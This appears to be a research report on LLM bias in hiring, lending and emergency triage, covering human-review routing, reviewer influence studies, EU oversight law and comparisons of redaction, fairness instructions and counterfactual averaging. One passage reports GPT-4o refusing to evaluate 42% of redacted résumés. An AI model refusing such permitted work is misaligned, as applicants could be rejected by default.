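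With several reviewers, the router can also choose who decides. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, asked 170 people to label 1,471 Twitter posts as offensive or not. Most were noticeably more accurate on one dialect than the other, but which dialect varied from person to person, so in principle their biases could offset one another. The table compares the classifier alone with a version that learned how much weight to give each person.

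| System | All posts | African-American English | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 78% | 80% | 76% |
| Classifier and people | 85% | 83% | 87% |

Accuracy improved for both dialects, but the 4-point gap reversed instead of closing. Two variants designed for fairness left gaps of 4 and 6 points. The standard errors are 2 to 5 points, so the reversal is uncertain. The number of people required is a bigger problem for most employers. When the system could consult only a limited committee, it needed about 60 members to match or beat the classifier. Without a router, a simple majority vote of the roughly ten people who labelled each post was right about 87% of the time.

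Training such a router requires correct answers, and employers rarely know whether the people they rejected would have done well. The obvious substitute is the reviewers' own decisions, but this can build their bias into the router, as Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, show with a simple model. Each reviewer is always right about one group and right half the time about the other. If a share a of reviewers is biased against women and the router starts by picking reviewers at random, then

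accuracy for men − accuracy for women = a − 0.5

With 80% of reviewers biased against women, accuracy is 90% for men and 60% for women. The router learns to rely on reviewers who agree with the majority, so more training doesn't reduce the gap. The proposed remedy is to start with outside information about which reviewers are likely to judge which cases well. For an employer, that would mean testing recruiters before training the router.

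Charusaie and Samadi (2024) point out in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* that combining a fair model with fair reviewers can produce unfair decisions. Suppose that the model alone would accept 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and so would the reviewers. A router sends half of each group to the reviewers and leaves the rest to the model. If the model and the reviewers each get mostly women they would reject, each might accept only 20 of their 50. If they each get mostly men they would accept, each might accept 30 of their 50. The combined system then accepts 40 women and 60 men. Charusaie and Samadi's method trains the model and router together, with limits on both the gap between groups and the number of reviews.

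Routing can change how accurate the reviewers are. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that three deferral methods sent people a disproportionate share of the rarer type of case. In a separate experiment, 226 people each sorted 150 images of galaxies into two types. People whose queue was mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people with a balanced queue. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers. A recruiter whose queue is mostly weak applicants might make the same mistake, so mixing in some random cases may help for this reason too.

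### No direct test on LLM decisions so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether using a disparity signal to route LLM decisions to human reviewers reduces the gap between groups. Recent research on routing has other aims. *Policy-as-Skill* (2026) measures how well LLM systems identify the cases that need human review. Its best-balanced version reached an F1 score of 0.854, compared with 0.695 for a conventional system that looks up relevant documents. That score measures agreement with reference labels, so a system could score well without reducing a demographic gap. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) introduces a deferral method with no fairness constraint and warns that the pattern of deferrals could reveal demographic information about loan applicants.

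An organisation can fill part of this gap with its own records. It draws 1,000 past applications at random and has recruiters decide them without seeing the model's decisions. Each application then has both a model decision and a human one, so the organisation can use the formula to calculate what any routing rule would have produced. This takes 100 hours, and comparing five rules this way takes much less work than trying each one on live applicants.

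The swap rule is the weak point because only about 120 of the 1,000 applications would flip. With 60 women and 60 men, the estimate of the gender gap in the recruiters' own decisions could be off by about 18 points either way, which amounts to about 2 points across the whole pool. Having recruiters decide another 480 flipped applications would take 48 more hours and reduce the whole-pool uncertainty to about 1 point.

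## Whether human reviewers correct a biased model

Human review reduces a disparity only if reviewers decide some cases differently from the model. A recruiter who sees the model's answer may go along with it, a tendency called automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to discount advice because it comes from a machine. This limits both the harm from a biased model and the benefit of a fair one.

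### Professionals who knew the advice was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested both tendencies in an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair for a job or a loan.

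The applicants were members of the public who had already completed a task. In the hiring version, they had added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. In the lending version, they had received money, which then tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. The rest saw grades from one of two simple statistical models (random forests, not LLMs). The "generic" model used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how each attribute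 affected the grade, so participants could see when being a man raised someone's grade.

Despite the warning, participants followed the generic model as readily as others followed the fair one. Without advice, they had favoured women and Germans. With the generic model, they favoured men and Germans. With the fair model, the gender bias disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. Participants had rated nationality as more important than gender, which may have made them less willing to let the grades change their minds about it. They could also still see nationality, although the fair model ignored it.

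Neither group followed the advice closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was 2 points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But even weak influence can create a disparity if it pushes many decisions in the same direction.

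The fair model changed the average result, but participants who had said they preferred a particular gender or nationality still chose it more often. This tendency was about equally strong with the fair model, the generic model and no model.

### Advice that favoured one race

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed biased advice much more closely. The 528 participants were US adults recruited online. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all similarly qualified. The fifth lacked the right background, so a careful participant had to pick two men from one group and one from the other. Names and membership in student or cultural associations signalled race.

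Participants first chose candidates without advice. They then completed three more screenings with recommendations that appeared to come from an AI, though the researchers had set them. One set of recommendations was neutral. The others favoured one group either every time (severe bias) or about as often as real résumé-matching models had favoured White candidates (moderate bias). The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

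| Recommendations | How often they favoured White candidates | How often participants chose two White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | Equal | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the model's disparity almost exactly when its bias was moderate, and followed its recommendations about 90% of the time when the bias was severe. Results for low-paid jobs were similar, with about 85% agreement under severe bias.

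The 90% figure is the share of screenings in which White candidates received two of the three interviews, not their share of all interviews. Each White candidate therefore had a 95% chance of selection and each of the others a 55% chance, a selection-rate ratio of 0.58. The ratio was 0.71 under moderate bias.

Participants' opinions of the advice did not reliably show how much it influenced them. Among those who called the recommendations poor, severe bias against White candidates for well-paid jobs still lowered the chance of a mostly White selection by about 45 percentage points. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed choices by only 4 points on average when it matched common racial stereotypes, but by 49 points when it ran against them. An employer therefore can't find out whether its reviewers rely on the model just by asking them.

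Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, and others took it afterwards. The test, which employers often use in unconscious-bias training, measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, White faces share a category with high status. Taking it first seemed to make choices less stereotypical, by about 13 points in some comparisons. For instance, participants chose Black candidates more often for well-paid jobs.

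The evidence for this effect is weak. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect on the difference between well-paid and low-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The result also pools all the screenings, including those without advice, so it doesn't show that the test helped people resist a biased model.

### Recruiters on a Danish job site

Aylin Caliskan, that experiment's senior author, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that researchers can almost never get real hiring data. Kaya and Bogers had such data for *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) because Kaya works for Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. They analysed 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025.

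For each vacancy, a model recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could review or skip these recommendations, then search the database by hand and contact suitable people, usually 15 to 25. The search results hid names, photos, birth dates and gender.

The table gives women's selection rate divided by men's. For the model, a candidate counts as selected if they ranked high enough that the recruiter would have contacted them by working straight down its list.

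| Candidates selected | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|
| By the model, for all vacancies | 0.70 |
| By recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| By recruiters, from the recommendations | 0.79 |
| By the same recruiters, in later searches | 0.88 |
| By those recruiters in total | 0.85 |

The recruiters' selections were more equal than the model's, and recruiters who had looked at the recommendations made the most equal selections. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together did better than either alone.

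The first finding is much stronger than the second. When recruiters checked the recommendations, the ratio was 0.71 among the model's top choices and 0.79 among the people they picked from the same lists. Both figures cover the same vacancies, so differences between jobs can't explain the improvement.

The comparison between checking and skipping is less secure because recruiters decided for themselves which vacancies to check, partly by difficulty and industry. The published averages imply that the model's ratio was about 0.68 for the skipped vacancies, compared with 0.71 for the others. The skipped vacancies may therefore have been ones where equal numbers were harder to achieve. That difference of 0.03 could account for much of the 0.04 advantage of checking the recommendations. (The paper gives the advantage as 0.063, which is actually the figure for the later searches alone.)

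The ratios also compare the people selected with everyone whose CV was available, whether or not they suited the job. If the site handles many vacancies for electricians, the women's rate will be low even if recruiters treat every qualified electrician equally. A ratio of 0.85 therefore does not measure discrimination, and a higher ratio is not always fairer. The study also couldn't track whether candidates received a job offer.

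Selections became more equal as recruiters looked more closely. Among recruiters who checked the recommendations, the ratio was 0.73 for the CVs shown on their screens, 0.78 for the CVs they opened and 0.85 for the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to deliberation, which is plausible, but they did not measure how long recruiters spent on each CV. The recruiters may instead have been removing unsuitable men from the search results. More equal selection did not seem to make the recommendations less attractive to candidates, since the share who responded positively was, if anything, very slightly higher.

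### How strongly does the model pull the reviewer?

The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In each, people's choices from the model's suggestions fell between what people chose alone and what the model recommended, or close to the model's recommendation. A simple measure of this influence is

pull = (result without advice − result with advice) / (result without advice − model's result)

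A pull of 0 means reviewers ignore the model, and a pull of 1 means they reproduce its disparity. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the pull was (49 − 90) / (49 − 100), or about 0.8, under severe bias and about 1 under moderate bias. For the Danish recruiters' picks from the recommendations, it was (0.81 − 0.79) / (0.81 − 0.71), or about 0.2, though allowing for the different mix of vacancies could raise this to about 0.4. These comparisons are rough because the scales differ, but the Danish recruiters clearly kept more of their own judgement.

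The pull determines how much of the benefit from routing survives. In the earlier example, the model had a 4-point gap overall and favoured men by 33 points in the 12% of applications that went to recruiters. If the recruiters see the model's answers,

gap left = share routed × (pull × model's gap + (1 − pull) × reviewers' own gap)

If the pull is 0.8 and the recruiters have no bias of their own, they leave a gap of 0.12 × 0.8 × 33, or about 3.2 points. The employer pays for 120 hours of review, which removes about 0.8 points. With a pull of 0.2, the same hours remove about 3.2 points.

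Differences between the studies could explain why the recommendations influenced reviewers much more in some than in others. Wilson and colleagues gave participants four similarly qualified candidates, so they had little reason to reject the recommendation and faced no penalty for accepting it. The Danish recruiters compared candidates who really differed, could ignore the whole list and search for others, and later saw how candidates responded. The European participants had real differences to weigh and money at stake, which may be why they followed the advice less than the Americans did.

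Professional experience alone is probably not enough, since the generic model also changed the HR and banking professionals' choices. Hiding identities may have helped the Danish recruiters by keeping them from acting on their own preferences, but it doesn't stop a reviewer from following a biased recommendation. No study varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

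Reviewers are unlikely to notice the bias in ordinary use. Most recent LLMs show gaps of a few points, which are far too small to see in a day's work, and their explanations for biased decisions can look reasonable. Reviewers can still correct such a model, but only by judging each case independently.

### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

The simplest way to get an independent judgement is to hide the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded a decision. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants chose evenly between the racial groups in their first screening, before seeing any advice. This supports the idea only indirectly, because no participant made a decision and then saw the model's answer for the same candidates. In Denmark, recruiters who picked from the recommendations chose slightly less equally than recruiters who skipped them, but the later searches were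 more equal than either.

If an employer sends only rejected applications to human review, recruiters know that the model rejected every applicant they see. Including some accepted applications prevents this. The review screen should also leave out the model's score, its explanation and the reason for the referral.

AI can influence a reviewer even without giving an answer. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but the software often helped define the job, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarise what candidates had said. If a summary leaves out an applicant's best achievement, a reviewer who reads only the summary can't consider it. Reviewers should therefore work from the application itself, with identifying details removed where necessary,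 and use criteria that people have checked.

Once the reviewer has decided, the software can show the model's answer. If the two differ, the reviewer's decision can stand, or a second person can decide without seeing either answer. If the first reviewer were allowed to reconsider, the model's answer could influence the decision, which the procedure was meant to prevent. The model's answer may occasionally reflect a relevant fact that the reviewer missed, so a second reviewer is the better choice when mistakes would have serious consequences.

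### Names, time and authority

Reviewers should usually not see an applicant's name or other demographic markers. In the European experiment, Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and this affected their choices even when the model ignored nationality. The Danish site hid such details and its recruiters did better than its model, though we can't tell from the study whether hiding them was the reason. But hiding identity can also stop reviewers from making allowances for disadvantaged applicants, as the French experiment with anonymous CVs found. Someone other than the reviewer should therefore check the results for each group.

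The evidence on whether more time helps reviewers is suggestive at best. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé, to imitate real screening, and did not test a longer limit. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the ratios may have varied from month to month because Jobindex told its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy during busy periods. An employer could test this with its own reviewers by randomly allowing three minutes for some applications and six for others. If the extra time doesn't make decisions more accurate or more equal, the employer could use it to review more cases instead.

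Reviewers also need real authority to disagree with the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the European participants afterwards and found that the interviewees put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to overrule the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends setting clear rules for overriding AI and giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

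A useful rule would list the job requirements that can justify a decision and require the same short explanation whether or not the reviewer agrees with the model. If reviewers have to explain only their disagreements, a busy reviewer has a reason to agree. A recruiter who must clear 100 applications a day, or whose manager questions every override, also has little practical authority to overrule the model.

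Overrides can also introduce bias. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that some participants overruled the fair model to favour the kind of applicant they preferred. An employer should record how often reviewers overturn the model in each direction for each group, because a high override rate is not a sign of success if most reversals favour the same group.

### Measuring the reviewers' own disparity

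An employer can give reviewers the same kind of test as the model. It makes two versions of each of several old applications, differing only in demographic markers, and gives the two versions to different reviewers. If reviewers normally work from redacted text, the versions should differ in the details that redaction leaves in. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not which applications are tests.

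People disagree more than repeated runs of a model do, so the flip rate will be high even without bias. Suppose two reviewers give different decisions on 30% of pairs. By the earlier approximation, detecting a 10-point gap takes

7.85 × 0.30 / 0.10² ≈ 240 pairs

The smaller test requires 480 reviews, or 48 hours at six minutes each. Detecting a 2-point gap would take almost 5,900 pairs. The smaller test may be enough when reviewers decide only 12% of cases, because even a 10-point gap in their decisions then adds little to the overall gap.

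Testing one person is much harder, because a reviewer who decides 100 applications with women's names and 100 with men's could show a gap of 14 points in either direction by chance. Measuring the whole team is more realistic, at least at first. At Jobindex, differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in how equal the selections were, though a team with less standardised procedures might vary more.

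If reviewers will see the model's answers in live use, the employer should also measure how much those answers influence them. One way is to take pairs of applications on which the model is known to be biased, show its answers to a random half of the reviewers, and compare the demographic gaps in the two halves' decisions. Another is to attach a deliberately wrong answer to some old applications and count how often reviewers accept it. Both tests are more informative than the overall rate of agreement, since a reviewer can agree with the model 90% of the time simply because most cases are easy.

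### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusal of a loan. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

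An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A recruiter who follows a model's rejections almost without exception could create a similar problem for an employer. (The Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so organisations should check the current text before relying on it.)

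Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants, assess individuals' creditworthiness and triage emergency patients.

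As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to such systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date for uses such as employment is 2 December 2027, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, it is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Until the employment duties apply, a European employer's main legal reason to involve people in automated decisions remains the GDPR, alongside ordinary discrimination law.

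Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to overrule a system, but it sets no target for how much bias they must correct. Participants in the European experiment still discriminated against women, although they could see how the generic model used gender, had been warned about it and could reject its advice. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should keep testing whether human control works, because ineffective oversight could make matters worse for the people affected.

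The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, sets a higher standard in *TechDispatch #2/2025*. It defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. This definition does not bind employers, but it is the right one for an organisation that wants to reduce bias. To meet it, the organisation has to compare its final decisions with those the model would have made alone, and show that the reviewers reduced the disparity between demographic groups without making the decisions less accurate.

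## The measures compared on the same cases, and used together

Most of the evidence on instructions, redaction and review comes from separate studies with different models, cases and definitions of bias. Comparing a 27% reduction in one study with a 3-point reduction in another therefore can't show which measure to choose. That requires running the same model on the same cases under each measure. Young and Matthews did this in their triage audit for a fairness instruction, redaction and step-by-step reasoning.

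### Emergency cases under four prompts

The researchers turned records of visits to one Boston emergency department into 9,368 short case descriptions. Each contained the patient's real complaint, vital signs, medications, age and gender, plus an invented first name. For 9,346 cases, they made a second version with the other gender and a new name typical of the same racial group. The other 22 involved complaints tied to one sex, such as prostate problems. Five models rated the urgency of every version at temperature zero, from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (least urgent).

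The baseline prompt told the model it was an experienced triage nurse and asked for a rating with a brief justification. The reasoning prompt told it to work through the complaint, the vital signs and the resources the patient would need before choosing a rating. The fairness instruction told it to use only clinical severity and not to let age, gender, race or name influence its judgement. The blind condition used the baseline prompt, but software had deleted the line with the patient's name, age and gender and changed the remaining pronouns to "they".

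In the table, a directional ratio above 1 means that women received the less urgent rating more often than men. The net gap follows from the flip rate and the ratio:

net gap = flip rate × (ratio − 1) / (ratio + 1)

Weighted kappa measures agreement between the model's ratings and those of the hospital's staff. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

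| Model | Prompt | Flip rate | Directional ratio | Net gap against women (points) | Agreement with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Baseline | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 | 0.60 |
| | Reasoning | 11.6% | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| | Instruction | 11.7% | 1.10 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| | Blind | 0.5% | 1.22 | 0.0 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Baseline | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 | 0.54 |
| | Reasoning | 57.5% | 1.35 | 8.6 | 0.36 |
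| | Instruction | 11.3% | 2.12 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| | Blind | 11.9% | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.45 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Baseline | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 | 0.44 |
| | Reasoning | 63.9% | 0.90 | −3.4 | −0.02 |
| | Instruction | 48.9% | 0.96 | −1.0 | 0.37 |
| | Blind | 63.5% | 0.99 | −0.3 | 0.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Baseline | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| | Reasoning | 46.9% | 1.04 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| | Instruction | 34.3% | 1.05 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
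| | Blind | 13.5% | 0.93 | −0.5 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Baseline | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| | Reasoning | 46.9% | 0.86 | −3.5 | 0.27 |
| | Instruction | 38.1% | 0.80 | −4.2 | 0.42 |
| | Blind | 4.8% | 0.99 | 0.0 | 0.42 |

The numbers don't support most of what Young and Matthews conclude about blinding and the fairness instruction. They conclude that blinding removed nearly all of Gemini's sensitivity to gender, left DeepSeek's flip rate unchanged but balanced the direction of its flips, and made the flips worse for Mistral and Nemotron. They also conclude that the instruction made Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano more sensitive to gender.

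### Flips between identical texts

The paper's appendix prints one case in full. The original patient is Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain, and her counterpart is DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same symptoms. Removing the name, age and gender leaves the same text for both, so every flip in the blind condition means the model gave two different answers to identical text. These flips set the noise floor and provide no information about the effect of gender.

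On this reading, the blind rows serve as a very good repeat test, although they weren't designed as one. The planned repeat test, described earlier, covered only Gemini, on about 500 cases, and ran through a different hosting provider from the main test. The blind rows fill these gaps and put the noise floor at about 0.5% for Gemini, 5% for GPT-4.1 Nano, 12% for DeepSeek, 14% for Mistral and 64% for Nemotron. The study had decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to random variation and to treat anything higher as a sign of gender sensitivity.

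For DeepSeek and Mistral, the noise floor is about as high as the baseline flip rate, so most of their baseline flips may have nothing to do with gender. In a further test on DeepSeek, 9.9% of ratings changed when the researchers replaced a name with another of the same gender and race, which is close to the 12.0% that changed when they changed both name and gender. *Compared to What?* found a similar pattern for DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions, where swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of answers and rewording one sentence changed 14.1%.

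Subtracting one rate from the other would be too simple, because the amount of noise depends on the text. Nemotron flipped less often on the full cases than on the blinded ones, perhaps because a case without an age is harder to rate. Still, whatever its directional ratio, a model that rates the same patient differently this often should not be used for triage.

The direction of the flips is better evidence, since random changes favour neither sex. In all five models the blind ratio is statistically indistinguishable from 1, as it should be for identical texts. The baseline ratios of 2.15 for DeepSeek and 1.34 for Gemini can't come from noise. So two of the five models rated women as less urgent, DeepSeek by 4.4 points and Gemini by 1.7. DeepSeek is also quite unstable.

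The averages don't show how much the bias varied between groups of patients. Gemini slightly favoured women under 45 but had a ratio of 2.13 against women of 65 and over. DeepSeek's worst category was chest pain, with 91 flips against women and 10 against men. Having a nurse rate every patient with chest pain would still leave about four-fifths of DeepSeek's net gap, because these cases, about an eighth of the sample, account for only about a fifth of it.

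### What the instruction and the reasoning did

The instruction reduced Gemini's net gap from 1.7 to 0.6 points with no loss of agreement, but it didn't change the flip rate. It had almost no effect on DeepSeek, the model with the largest gap.

The instruction created a disparity in GPT-4.1 Nano, which had been close to balance without it. With the instruction, the model gave men the less urgent rating often enough to produce a gap of 4.2 points, and its flip rate rose almost fourfold. Mistral's flip rate nearly tripled, but its ratio of 1.05 is compatible with no preference, so the instruction may only have made the model more erratic. Giving the models blinded cases together with the instruction would have tested this by measuring the noise under the instruction, and would also have tested the two measures in combination. Young and Matthews leave that to future work.

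The reasoning prompt did worst, lowering agreement with staff in all five models and nearly doubling DeepSeek's gap against women. Gemini's perfect ratio of 1.00 is not evidence of fairness, because with this prompt it put 93% of cases in the most urgent category.

Agreement with the hospital staff's ratings is an imperfect measure. The staff could see how ill a patient looked, and their ratings may also be biased. Even at baseline, Gemini put 1.6% of cases in the most urgent category, compared with 16.8% for the staff.

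### The condition that kept the patient's age

Blinding removed the patient's age, which triage needs, so Young and Matthews reran Gemini and DeepSeek on cases that kept the age but left out name and gender. They compared each answer with the model's answer to the original case, rather than to a swapped version. The flip rate here is the share of ratings that changed when name and gender were removed. For DeepSeek it was 12.9%, barely above its noise floor.

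With name and gender removed, they report a directional ratio of 1.25 for DeepSeek, compared with 1.00 when age was removed too, and infer that age carries the remaining gender bias. This doesn't follow, because without name and gender the woman's and man's versions are again the same text, so any gap between them can only be noise. A ratio that involves the original answers may just reflect the bias in those answers. If DeepSeek had originally rated women as too low a priority, hiding their gender should raise their urgency more often than men's, even if the new ratings were fair.

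In the additional tests, changing only the name, changing only the gender, and removing both each altered 18% to 19% of Gemini's ratings, while changing name and gender together had altered 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that Gemini's ratings are more stable when the name matches the gender. A simpler explanation is that the additional tests ran at a different hosting provider, while the original answers they were compared with seem to come from the main run.

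*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) also compares cases with and without demographic details. Adding a sentence with the patient's age, race and sex changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions. Some of those changes would probably have occurred with any extra sentence. The added sentence could also contradict the case, because the software's default age of 45 could be added to a question about a newborn.

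A hospital should therefore keep the patient's age, since nothing in the triage audit shows that doing so preserves a gender gap. DeepSeek's agreement fell from 0.54 to 0.45 under full blinding, but the paper doesn't report agreement for the cases that kept the age, so we can't tell how much accuracy keeping it would save.

### Instructions against redaction in hiring

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* compares a fairness instruction with name removal on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Five models scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under twelve male and twelve female names, and the overall score averaged 0.16 points higher with female names. Telling the models to disregard the name and gender, and not to infer gender from the name, reduced the gap to 0.14 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. In four of the models, deleting the names removed 0.135 points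 of a 0.139-point gap.

The name was the only difference between the versions, so deleting it was almost certain to work. The instruction's failure is more informative, though the study tried only one wording. The most useful result for practitioners is that the fifth model, GPT-4o, refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted résumés, in which software had replaced the name with "PRIVATE_PERSON". If screening software treats a missing answer as a rejection, redaction could lead to the rejection of about two in five applicants. A more neutral label such as "the candidate" might prevent these refusals, but this needs testing.

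There is less evidence for lending. The closest comparison is by Christian and Mazor, whose 65 yes-or-no decisions include loan applications. Besides the instructions described earlier, they tested giving the model a redacted version of a case after it had read the full one in the same conversation, and telling it to judge only the redacted version. Race and gender no longer had a significant effect, but the answers differed in log-odds by 3.8 (Qwen2.5-7B) and 7.3 (GPT-4.1) from those of a model that had never seen the full case, compared with 1.3 and 3.9 without any measure. Redaction should therefore happen before the model's conversation starts.

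Leaving the redaction to the deciding model is also risky. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for sending a redacted case to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases, and in a third of those it left gendered pronouns in the text.

Activation editing reduced bias more than instructions did on the same cases in résumé tests by Karvonen and Marks and, less reliably, in those by Nguyen and Tan. Employers that run the model themselves can use it when they can't delete demographic markers.

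### What happens when an organisation combines them

The effects of two measures don't simply add up, because both may act on the same marker. Suppose an employer tests all four combinations and finds these gaps.

| | No instruction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 4.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Redacted text | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The instruction reduces the gap by 1.8 points when used alone, but adds nothing after redaction because the model has no name left to disregard. It could still help with proxies that redaction leaves in, such as languages, but proving this would require a large test. At a flip rate of 3%, just distinguishing a gap of 0.5 points from zero takes about 9,400 pairs. An instruction can also have drawbacks, as GPT-4.1 Nano shows. Unless a test on redacted cases shows a benefit, the sensible default is to leave it out.

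Redaction also limits the swap rule to the markers that remain in the text. Software could swap the name in the original application instead, but a flip would then show that the name could have changed the decision if it had been left in, and reviewers would spend their time on decisions that the name didn't affect. The original is still needed for checking the redaction and for audits, so it needs to be stored separately.

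An order that respects these constraints looks like this.

1. Store the original application under a reference number, with access for very few people. Keep any demographic data in a separate file.
2. Redact a copy before any model reads it, including a model that only writes summaries.
3. Check the copy for missed markers by redacting a swapped version of the original and comparing the two.
4. Let the model decide from the redacted copy, and swap the remaining proxies to choose cases for review.
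5. Give reviewers the redacted copy without the model's answer.
6. Reveal the name once the decision is final, so that someone can invite the applicant.
7. Have an auditor use the reference numbers to compare each group's results.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong because recruiters who see names can bring back the bias that redaction removed. The biased recruiters in the earlier routing example would add back 1.2 points, more than twice the amount that remains after redaction in the table above.

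### Combining the answers to both versions

Instead of hiding the marker, one can ask the model about two versions of the case that differ only in the marker, then combine the answers. The result is the same whichever version describes the real applicant, so the swapped marker can't affect it, apart from noise. Young and Matthews propose this for triage, using the most common of the two ratings, but they report no results. Their rule gives no answer when the two ratings differ, which is the only time combining them matters.

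A workable rule has to settle cases where the two versions get different decisions. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the screener accepted both versions in 400 pairs and exactly one in 120. Accepting everyone with at least one yes closes the gap but raises the acceptance rate from 46% to 52%. Requiring two also closes it but lowers the rate to 40%. In triage, taking the more urgent rating is safer but puts more patients in the urgent queue. An employer that already runs swapped versions for routing can also send the disagreements to a recruiter.

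Where the model supplies a score or a probability, averaging is better. If it gives the woman's version a 46% chance of a yes and the man's version 58%, both get 52%. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, proved that a weighted average of this kind is the most accurate prediction possible under a strict fairness condition, namely that a person's result must not change with their group. For gender, with p as the share of women,

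combined score = p × score of woman's version + (1 − p) × score of man's version

They also calculated what fairness costs in accuracy. Measured as squared error, the cost is

extra error = p(1 − p) × average of (woman's expected outcome − man's expected outcome)²

where the two expected outcomes belong to the same person as a woman and as a man. If half the applicants are women and the outcomes differ by 0.2, the extra error is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. If gender makes no difference to the outcome, fairness costs nothing. When the "outcome" is an employer's past hiring decisions, the difference may itself be discrimination, and the lost accuracy is then only a loss of skill at reproducing it.

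An LLM screener only partly satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Averaging makes any model fair with respect to a correct swap, but the claim about accuracy holds only if the underlying predictions were already the best possible. More importantly, a correct swap in this theory changes everything that would have been different if the person had belonged to the other group, perhaps including their degree and career, while a name swap changes only the name. Zhou and colleagues show that errors in the swap do limited damage if predictions change smoothly with the input, but an LLM's decision can flip after a harmless rewording, so their result doesn't guarantee that the damage would be limited for an LLM.

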